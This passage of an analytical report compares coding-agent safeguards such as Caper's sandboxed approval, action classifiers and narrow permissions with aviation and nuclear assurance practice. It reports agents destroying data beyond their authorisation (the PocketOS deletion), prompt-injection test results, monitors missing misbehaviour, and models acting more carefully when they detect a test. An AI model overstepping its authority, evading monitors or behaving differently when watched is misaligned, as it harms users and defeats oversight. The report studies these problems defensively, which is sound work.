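3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected files.
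4. A separate model compares the report with the user's task. If it approves, the changes remain and the agent receives the output. If it objects, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. In SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks, an agent can cause harm by carrying out a legitimate request naively. The researchers built the second set themselves. In each of its 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files.

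| Approval system | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm from hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode, with substitute models | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The second column favours Caper, since the tasks contain the kind of harm it was built to detect. The auto mode results are also weak evidence about Anthropic's product, because the researchers used a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The two middle rows are a fairer comparison because only the approval method changed.

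Caper also distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. Every dangerous task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked 1.0% of these twins. Without the report, the same model had to predict the effects from the command and the files involved. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the twins. A model that can only guess at a command's effects can be safe by refusing often, while observing the effects lets it base refusals on what the command does. The median decision took about three seconds, no longer than without the report. However, the agent safely completed fewer of the SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than when nothing checked it (57.4%), mainly because it declined or paused more often.

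The decision also has to come before the changes become final. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the tasks with hidden behaviour still ended in harm. On SABER, it did no better than having no approval, because undoing changes cannot recall a password that has already left the computer.

Caper can observe and undo only what happens inside the container. In the PocketOS deletion, the damage happened at Railway, a cloud provider. Caper could have reported that a command had read a protected file and tried to contact Railway, but not that the volume there held a live database. The approving model would have had to infer that or refuse the command because that information was missing. A malicious program might also behave differently during the trial run, and the researchers did not test Caper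 against attackers who adapt to it.

### A control that improves with the model

Action classifiers and Caper's approver are themselves models, so how well these external controls work depends on how good the models are. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave Caper's reports to a weaker model, 33.3% of the tasks with hidden behaviour ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for the stronger one. The reports helped the weaker model recognise harmless commands, cutting the share of twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%. But they did not help it stop harmful commands, and the share of tasks ending in harm was lower without the reports, at 25.5%.

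A better model can therefore reduce two factors in the formula for expected harm. If a new generation took half as many harmful actions and its classifier missed half as large a share of them, expected harm would fall to a quarter. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the mistakes a better agent still makes are likely to be less obvious and so harder for a classifier to catch.

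Better information can improve a classifier without a new model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions to find weaknesses in auto mode. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The added information comes from the software around the agent, so the classifier can use it without seeing the agent's own account.

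A model used as a check can also fail for the same reasons as the agent it checks. Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and the agent in Ji and colleagues' test was Sonnet 4.6 in April. Unless Anthropic had changed the classifier by then, the same model chose the wrong target and then judged whether that choice was authorised. Withholding the agent's explanations prevents it from persuading the classifier, but doesn't change how the classifier interprets the user's instructions. Nobody has yet published a comparison that shows how much a classifier from another developer would add. A team that relies on a model-based classifier also has to measure its performance again whenever the underlying model changes, since newer models have sometimes been worse at staying within what their users authorised.

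## How much reliability can testing prove?

The rarer the failures, the more trials a team needs to measure the reliability of an agent or a classifier. For very rare failures the number becomes impractical, which is the main reason safety engineers hesitate to rest a case on a component's measured reliability. A test record with no failures can mean that the component is extremely reliable or that testing stopped too early. Safety engineers are also more concerned with catastrophic failures than with average performance. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), every safety-critical field sets target probabilities specifically for catastrophic failures.

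### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small,

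p ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and its formula is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

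A team therefore needs about 30,000 representative trials without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 actions. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, gives figures for a much easier target, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Meeting that target takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

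Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not low for a busy agent, which would have a 63% chance of at least one failure over 10,000 actions. The hypothetical team whose agents take 20,000 consequential actions a year would have an 86% chance of at least one failure each year.

The upper bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that basing decisions on such bounds out of caution can backfire. Suppose an old model failed 20 times in 10,000 trials and a new one has not failed in 800. The upper bound is about 0.29% for the old model and 0.37% for the new one, so a team that compared bounds would keep the old model. But at the old model's failure rate, 800 trials without a failure would happen only about one time in five, so the new model is probably better.

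### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every ten billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts.

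One way to estimate a program's reliability is to extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the reliability target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later repair removes less of the risk. In one command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold.

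The other shortcut is to run several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already shown that separately written programs can fail together far more often than that. Butler and Finelli add that no practical experiment could confirm independence at very low failure rates. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure. If they then concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

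Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours of operation without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50%, but the chance of another million at only about 0.1%. Anyone confident about the million hours after such a short test must have been confident before it began.

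### Proof, simplicity and history

That kind of confidence needs evidence from outside the test. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain errors, and that they apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. A proof also needs a precise statement of what the program must do. Engineers can write one for "no command may change files outside this folder", but nobody has written one for "do only what the user would approve".

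Simplicity makes errors less likely and easier to find. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few parts interact and their failures affect each other in simple ways. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems. This favours relying on a narrow permission rather than a language model for safety, although the operating system that enforces the permission is complex.

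Success with earlier products is limited evidence that a new one will be reliable. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of resemblance. Long use of the same product is better evidence, but it is available only after people have depended on the product for years. American telephone exchanges, for example, reportedly met their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

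Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect the improvement to be dramatic. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the checking program judged each result correctly.

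### What the tests of coding agents prove

In Trajectory Labs' test, none of the 720 prompt-injection attempts on each Claude model succeeded when the action classifier was on. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate. But the test consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario have the same outcome, nine of them add no information, and the bound for 72 trials is about 4%.

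The right figure is somewhere between these two. If the results of repeated runs have a correlation of ρ, ten runs provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.7 independent runs per scenario, which gives a bound of about 1.5%. The correlation is probably not zero, because Schneier reports a 20.0% success rate for 15 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, well below the 38% that independent attempts would produce at the single-attempt rate of 3.1%. A team that wants a tighter bound should therefore add new scenarios before it adds more runs of the old ones. Testing three Claude models on the same 72 scenarios does not solve this problem, because it adds no new scenarios.

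A bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, which under the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%. Yet in the test of graphical interfaces that VentureBeat reported, a single attack on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time. The results are compatible because the challenge covered only one assistant, with one secret and explicit rules about email. Similarly, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, but more often when attacks came through tools.

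Anthropic measured the classifier's 17% miss rate for overeager actions on only 52 cases from real work, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many cases. The test on 1,000 artificial data leaks gives a much narrower range for the miss rate, roughly 4.4% to 7.3%, but only for leaks like the ones Anthropic generated.

The set of real cases is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to notice and label it. As models improve, such cases become rarer, which makes it harder to measure how well the classifier handles the agent's remaining mistakes. Collecting 52 cases takes about 52,000 actions if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and about 520,000 if one in 10,000 is.

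### Why language models are harder to test

All these calculations depend on the trials resembling later use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. The problem is worse for a coding agent, because its users can ask for almost anything. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that even the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates upper bounds on an agent's chance of completing a dangerous task, but cautions that these bounds depend on assumptions about how test results carry over to use, and that audits do not check these assumptions.

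The actions within one session are not independent trials either. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on what came before. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy, for example, may act on that mistake 50 times. Ten thousand actions from 20 long sessions are therefore much weaker evidence than 10,000 actions that each come from a separate session.

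Updates also make reliability harder to prove. After any repair to a safety-critical program, Littlewood and Strigini would want a long period without failures before trusting it as much as they did previously, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. A new model can differ from the last one in far more ways than a repaired program does, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving users' work alone. The hypothetical team would need 18 months to accumulate 30,000 consequential actions, but OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 in April and the one for GPT-5.6 in June.

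A large developer can collect that many actions much faster, and OpenAI has measured severe actions at a rate of 1 in 10,000 turns. But at this scale a model has to judge the results, which raises the doubt Littlewood and Strigini described in 2011. OpenAI's monitor tended to underrate misbehaviour that its instructions did not describe, so the true rate could be higher.

Attackers also invalidate the calculation, because they choose the inputs. If one web page in a million contains wording that makes an agent leak its passwords, random testing will almost never find it, and the measured failure rate will be close to zero. But an attacker who discovers the wording can put it on every page the agent is likely to read.

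Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Test material often contains clues, such as an invented company or a password left in an obvious place. If a model is more careful when it detects such clues, its test results will be better than its behaviour in use, and more trials of the same kind will not correct the error. Sol was only slightly better than chance at telling OpenAI's simulated coding sessions from real ones, but that check does not cover tests with planted attacks or artificial emergencies.

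### How much reliability is enough

Someone who prefers to rely on better models can correctly reply that classifiers and human reviewers face the same statistical limits. But a check can be useful even if it fails much more often than would be acceptable for an unguarded agent. Suppose a team wants harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions. It could run 3,000 clean trials to show that the agent attempts something harmful less than once in 1,000 actions, then test the check on 30 harmful actions. If the check catches them all, that shows it misses fewer than 10% of such attempts. Together, the two results put the rate of harm below 1 in 10,000 with about a tenth of the trials needed to show this for the agent alone, though with slightly less confidence, since either bound could be wrong.

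However, this works only if the 30 test cases resemble the harmful actions the agent would take in real use. If an agent attempts harm at most once in 1,000 actions, collecting 30 real cases takes at least 30,000 actions on average, which cancels the reduction in testing. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with multiple versions of a program, where engineers had to either measure joint failures directly or rely on an assumption they could not test. A team can avoid this statistical problem only for actions that permissions block by design, and it must then trust the software that enforces those permissions.

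The checks in use today also fail often enough to measure easily. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the planted dangerous commands, and its classifier let through 11%. With 1,053 cases, the margin of error for each figure is about two percentage points, so sample size is not the experiment's main weakness.

A second reply is that most software does not need failure rates as low as aviation demands, and Littlewood and Strigini agree that testing can establish more modest ones. They reject the fixed limits that other writers have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Sometimes a modest rate is already an improvement, as in their example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons also make many errors. By the same reasoning, an agent that replaces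 error-prone manual work has to be compared with the people who did that work.

The error rate a team can tolerate depends mainly on what an error costs. Suppose the hypothetical team, with its 20,000 actions a year, accepts an expected loss of $1,000 a year from each type of error and has no other checks. If an error costs $100, the team can tolerate ten a year, or one in 2,000 actions, and 6,000 clean trials would be enough to demonstrate that rate. If the error is deleting a live database, at a cost of $1 million, the team can tolerate one in 20 million actions, which would take 60 million clean trials to demonstrate. Testing can establish the first rate for each new model, but to guard against the deletion, the team would do better to withhold the credential that makes it possible.

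## How does aviation decide when software or a tool may be trusted?

Aviation also sets the tolerable error rate by how much harm an error could do. For the worst errors, that rate is too low to confirm by testing, and an aircraft often needs the function that might fail. Regulators therefore control how carefully engineers develop the software and how much harm it can do if it fails.

### From severity to a target

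The process starts with a hazard assessment, in which engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do and work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts these failures into five classes by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a probability limit for each class except the mildest.

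| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

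The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure, 10⁻⁹, by dividing an allowed accident rate among failure conditions. If aircraft systems are allowed to cause one accident in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each condition may occur once in a billion hours. If 2,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a condition exactly at that limit would have about a one-in-six chance of ever occurring.

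Designers must show that a catastrophic failure is unlikely. They must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however small the chance, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. By that rule, PocketOS's two sets of written rules count as a single safeguard.

The FAA also wants manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where they can, and otherwise to shorten the time they last. A backup that has stopped working without anyone noticing leaves the aircraft one fault away from disaster. A coding agent is in a similar position when its sandbox has failed to start and the user hasn't noticed.

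### What DO-178C demands

Manufacturers know how often pumps and circuits fail, and can combine those rates to show that a system meets its target. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, not because it wears out. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, explains that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes. Aviation instead requires a development process that finds and removes them. The main standard for this process is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011.

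DO-178C has five levels, and the hazard assessment determines which one applies. Each level has objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every decision, and the effect of each condition in it |
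| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

At level A, engineers trace every requirement down to the lines of code that implement it, and trace the code back to the requirements. They write their tests from the requirements, not from the code, and then measure which parts of the code those tests reached. This measurement shows whether the tests were thorough, and it can expose code that no requirement calls for. Holloway stresses in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that it is not another kind of test.

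The measure for level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program lets the thrust reversers open only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the left or the right wheels are turning. One test is enough to run the statement that opens them, and two produce both outcomes of the decision. MC/DC requires tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes four tests, while testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, and testing every combination would take 1,024.

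The tests also have to cover abnormal conditions. An FAA guide to the changes in DO-178C points out that this is only possible if the requirements specify the correct response. A level A process could have caught the flaw in Kimi-K3's import service only if somebody had written a requirement about hostile files.

Beside each level, Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* prints the maximum rate for the failure condition on the aircraft. This makes it easy to mistake the level for a failure rate of the software itself. Nobody has shown that a level A program fails less than once in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli calculated that no practical test could show it.

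The case for DO-178C depends heavily on experience. Holloway noted in 2012 that investigators had not attributed any fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error under the previous edition. He also found that the standard gave little reason for many of its requirements. For example, the stated rationale for testing every statement at level C is that the committee "deemed" it satisfactory. A good record with conventional programs is weaker evidence about AI-written ones, whose errors may be of a different kind.

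Holloway also explains that DO-178C covers only whether software meets its requirements. Other processes have to ensure that the requirements are safe, so that software that meets them is safe too. If a requirement is wrong, engineers can meet every DO-178C objective and still deliver a dangerous function.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added such a function to the 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down as the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

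The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, and the rule against single failures applies only to conditions rated catastrophic. In choosing that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the tail movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing only the tail movement, not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and conflicting readings of speed and altitude.

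MCAS did what its requirements specified, so further testing against those requirements would not have revealed the danger. Boeing's redesign reduces the harm MCAS can do when its information is wrong. The new version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and makes movements small enough for pilots to overcome with the control column.

After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to get clearer documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, and the 2024 guidance does this. If a design depends on the crew, the manufacturer should verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If it can't verify all three, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

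Approval prompts for coding agents depend on a similar assumption about how people behave, and most of Anthropic's testers did not behave that way. A toolmaker that relied on such prompts to prevent a catastrophe would fail the FAA's check, no matter how well the prompts themselves worked.

### Trusting a tool or checking its output

Engineers use software tools to write and test flight software, and a faulty tool could introduce or hide an error. Qualification is formal evidence that a tool is dependable enough for a particular use. *DO-330 Introduction*, by the aviation consultancy AFuzion, says a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process in DO-178C and nobody verifies its output. Developers rarely qualify their compilers, for example, because they test the compiled program.

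Section 12.2 of DO-178C determines how strictly a tool must be qualified, and a companion standard, DO-330, describes the work involved. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, the tool qualification level (TQL) depends on three criteria and on the level of the flight software, with TQL-1 being the strictest.

| What a fault in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
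| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team drops another step because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that writes flight code belongs in the first row. One that reviews code belongs in the third row, or in the second if the team uses its review to justify skipping another check.

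Suppose a supplier wants a language model to write a level A flight control function from approved requirements. The supplier can leave the model unqualified and verify everything it writes. Engineers compare the code with the requirements, test it under normal and abnormal conditions, and measure its MC/DC coverage. All the evidence is about the code, so the model can be unreliable and its developer can replace it at any time. But the supplier saves only the effort of writing the code, and checking is a large part of the cost at level A. If a model also writes the tests or does the review, someone has to verify that work too or qualify the model for it.

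The other option is to qualify the model at TQL-1 and skip some of the checks on its output. Rapita Systems describes the rigour required at the strictest tool levels as close to that for level A software. Some conventional code generators have reached TQL-1. These generators use fixed rules to translate diagrams with exact meanings into code, so engineers can specify the correct output for every permitted diagram and test each rule.

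The supplier of a language model would have difficulty at almost every step. It would need to define correct output for ordinary English requests that can have several reasonable meanings. It would also need to trace each requirement on the tool to the part that implements it, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and no identifiable group of them implements "check the array length". Measuring code coverage would reveal little, because almost any prompt runs nearly all of the program that does the model's arithmetic. The supplier would also have to freeze the model. The FAA's guide warns that even changing a conventional code generator's options may change the code it generates, and that developers must analyse the effect.

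Fixed settings can make a model give the same answer to the same prompt, which removes one common objection to trusting it. But that answer can still be wrong, and a slight change in the prompt may produce different code.

The supplier could also let an unqualified model write the code and have a qualified tool check it. If the tool checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its requirements, it can be far simpler than the model that wrote the code and the proof, and it would need only TQL-4 or TQL-5. This works for requirements that engineers can express mathematically, but the supplier would still need evidence for everything else.

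The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same approach to AI tools. It told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that a tool may not need qualification if people verify its output "fully and independently" (EASA, 2026). If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a degree that matches the risk. The company that He and colleagues studied would not meet the verification condition, because many changes there went in without human review.

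### How architecture lowers the demand on a component

Designers can also reduce how much depends on any one component. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* describes how another guideline, ARP4754B, allocates assurance levels to the subsystems of an aircraft. If an error in one component could cause a catastrophe by itself, that component's development has to meet level A. If a catastrophe would require two independent components to fail, the designer can develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B.

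This reduction is modest, since two level D components never satisfy level A together, however independent they appear. Designers also have to show that the components do not share a cause of error, such as the same misunderstood requirement. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that writing a program twice is not enough. According to the FAA's guide, the part of DO-178C on dissimilar versions does not address lower levels.

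Partitioning lets components of different levels share one computer. It prevents a less trusted program from changing another's memory or taking its processing time, much as a sandbox confines a coding agent. Software that enforces the partition must meet the highest level of any program it separates. By the same rule, a sandbox protecting a live database would need as much scrutiny as the database justifies, however good the model inside the sandbox is.

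Run-time assurance goes further and lets an aircraft use a complex function that nobody can fully verify. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. The standards organisation ASTM International published a practice for it, F3269, in 2017, first for drones and later for aircraft systems more generally. The design has three parts besides the complex function:

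- A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the region in which it can still recover.
- A switch takes control away from the complex function if it is.
- A simple backup, developed to a high standard, brings the aircraft back to safety.

The monitor has to act before the limit itself, because recovery takes time. For a drone that must stay above a height h, descends at speed v, takes t seconds to respond and can then slow its descent at a rate a, the switch must happen at or above

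h + v × t + v²/(2a)

If the floor is 50 metres and the aircraft is descending at 10 metres per second, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the backup must take over at 70 metres. Engineers can verify this calculation without knowing why the complex function is commanding the descent. However, the monitor will sometimes interrupt a manoeuvre that would have ended safely at 55 metres.

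This protection covers only the limits engineers have defined, and it works only while the monitor's data is correct. A monitor that relied on the same faulty sensor as MCAS would have accepted every command to push the nose down.

A narrow permission is the closest equivalent to the monitor for a coding agent. An action classifier occupies the same position, but it isn't simple enough for engineers to verify in the same way. The backup is usually easier to build for a coding agent, because a harness can refuse a command, whereas an aircraft needs something else to fly it. However, stopping an agent halfway through a change to a database may leave the data unusable.

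### Rules for machine learning in 2026

Aviation does not yet have a finished standard for machine learning on aircraft. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that certification requires developers to trace each function to a documented requirement. A trained model, however, derives its behaviour from data. Its developers have to show that the data were suitable, establish the limits within which the model works, and find out what it does outside them, and high average accuracy does not settle any of these points.

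EASA has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, set out general requirements for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular fields of aviation, and Bailey (2025) expected it in 2026 (*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June, EASA issued draft guidance on systems that operate with little or no human intervention. By EASA's definitions, a coding agent whose user approves each action resembles the cooperating systems in the first proposal, and one that works alone for hours resembles the systems in the draft guidance.

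EASA expects regulators to ask whether the human role is realistic. It warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and the 737 MAX accidents had already shown this.

The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, requires that AI be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The roadmap's principles, listed in an FAA (2024) presentation, include using existing regulation as far as possible and distinguishing learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA also planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing their documents.

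The technical standard has taken longer than planned. A joint group from EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International has worked on machine learning since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for the supporting guidance.

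*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses run-time assurance as one way to limit the risk and concludes that certification still needs significant advances. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds a structured safety argument for a level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway, using the system as a test case for the method.

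### Where coding agents differ

Aviation does not treat all software as level A, and level E has no objectives at all. Few software companies could reasonably treat all their code as level A, because tracing every change to written requirements, with an independent check, would cancel much of the speed they gain from AI. They could grade their work as aviation does, requiring little evidence for a page mock-up and a great deal for code that changes customers' records.

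A flight control function also does one job, under operating conditions its designers have declared. Users may ask a coding agent for almost anything, so a team cannot list all its functions in advance and assess each one. The team can instead list the agent's credentials and assess the worst that could be done with each. For PocketOS, this would have meant asking what the holder of an account-wide token could delete.

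Another difference is that the FAA excludes sabotage from its definition of the outside events a safety assessment must consider, and aviation covers security in separate standards. Prompt injection is deliberate, so there is no useful equivalent of a limit per flight hour for it.

Finally, aviation standards assume that a product changes slowly. The previous edition of DO-178 stayed in force for almost two decades, and US airlines waited 20 months for permission to fly the 737 MAX again. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within half a year. A supplier that spent a year qualifying one of these models would finish with evidence about a version most of its engineers no longer used.

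## How does the nuclear industry limit its reliance on software?

Nuclear regulators check how engineers develop software, as aviation regulators do, but they also limit how far a reactor's safety may depend on it. In Britain, an operator can claim only modest reliability for a computer system that protects a reactor, and must add different equipment to meet any stricter target. This applies the principle of defence in depth, which uses several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm.

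### Five levels, beginning with quality

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described the principle's five levels in its influential *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), and its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses them. The last column below gives a loose comparison with coding agents.

| Level | Purpose | Main means in a nuclear plant | Rough counterpart for a coding agent |
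|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation | A reliable model that keeps to its scope |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control and limiting systems, surveillance | Tests, monitoring, action classifiers |
| 3 | Control the accidents designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Sandboxes and narrow permissions |
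| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit the damage | Extra equipment, accident management | Undo periods, cancelling credentials |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant | Off-site backups, warnings to customers |

The first level of defence in depth is the quality of the plant itself, so controls are not a substitute for good components. The IAEA gives priority to prevention because it is generally more effective and more predictable than dealing with the consequences. Equipment tends to perform worse once a plant has left its normal state. The IAEA also forbids operators to use accident management as an excuse for poor design at the earlier levels. By that rule, the maker of an AI coding agent could not excuse the agent's unsafe behaviour by saying that customers should have had backups.

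For a few failures, no independent second layer of protection is feasible. If the steel vessel around the reactor core suddenly broke, designers could not rely on anything behind it to contain the accident, so they concentrate on preventing the break by choosing the right material, adding extra strength and requiring regular inspections. Some software faults are similar. If nobody has written down a pricing rule, for example, the customer depends on the agent to ask about it rather than get it wrong.

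Level 4 depends on having time to act. Most severe reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to work out what has failed and restore it, partly because the plant can absorb a lot of heat. By contrast, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. An undo period, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows, gives a software team some time to respond.

### Why identical channels fail together

The levels protect against more failures if they are independent, so that whatever disables one doesn't disable the next. A fire or flood can cause an accident and also disable the equipment meant to control it, so designers put duplicate safety systems in separate places. But separating the duplicates doesn't protect against a software fault if they all run the same faulty program.

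The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was one of the first to use a computer-based system as its main protection. In June 1989, the MP Malcolm Bruce asked the government whether it was wise to rely solely on computers for reactor safety. The minister replied that a second system without computers would back up the first (Hansard, 1989).

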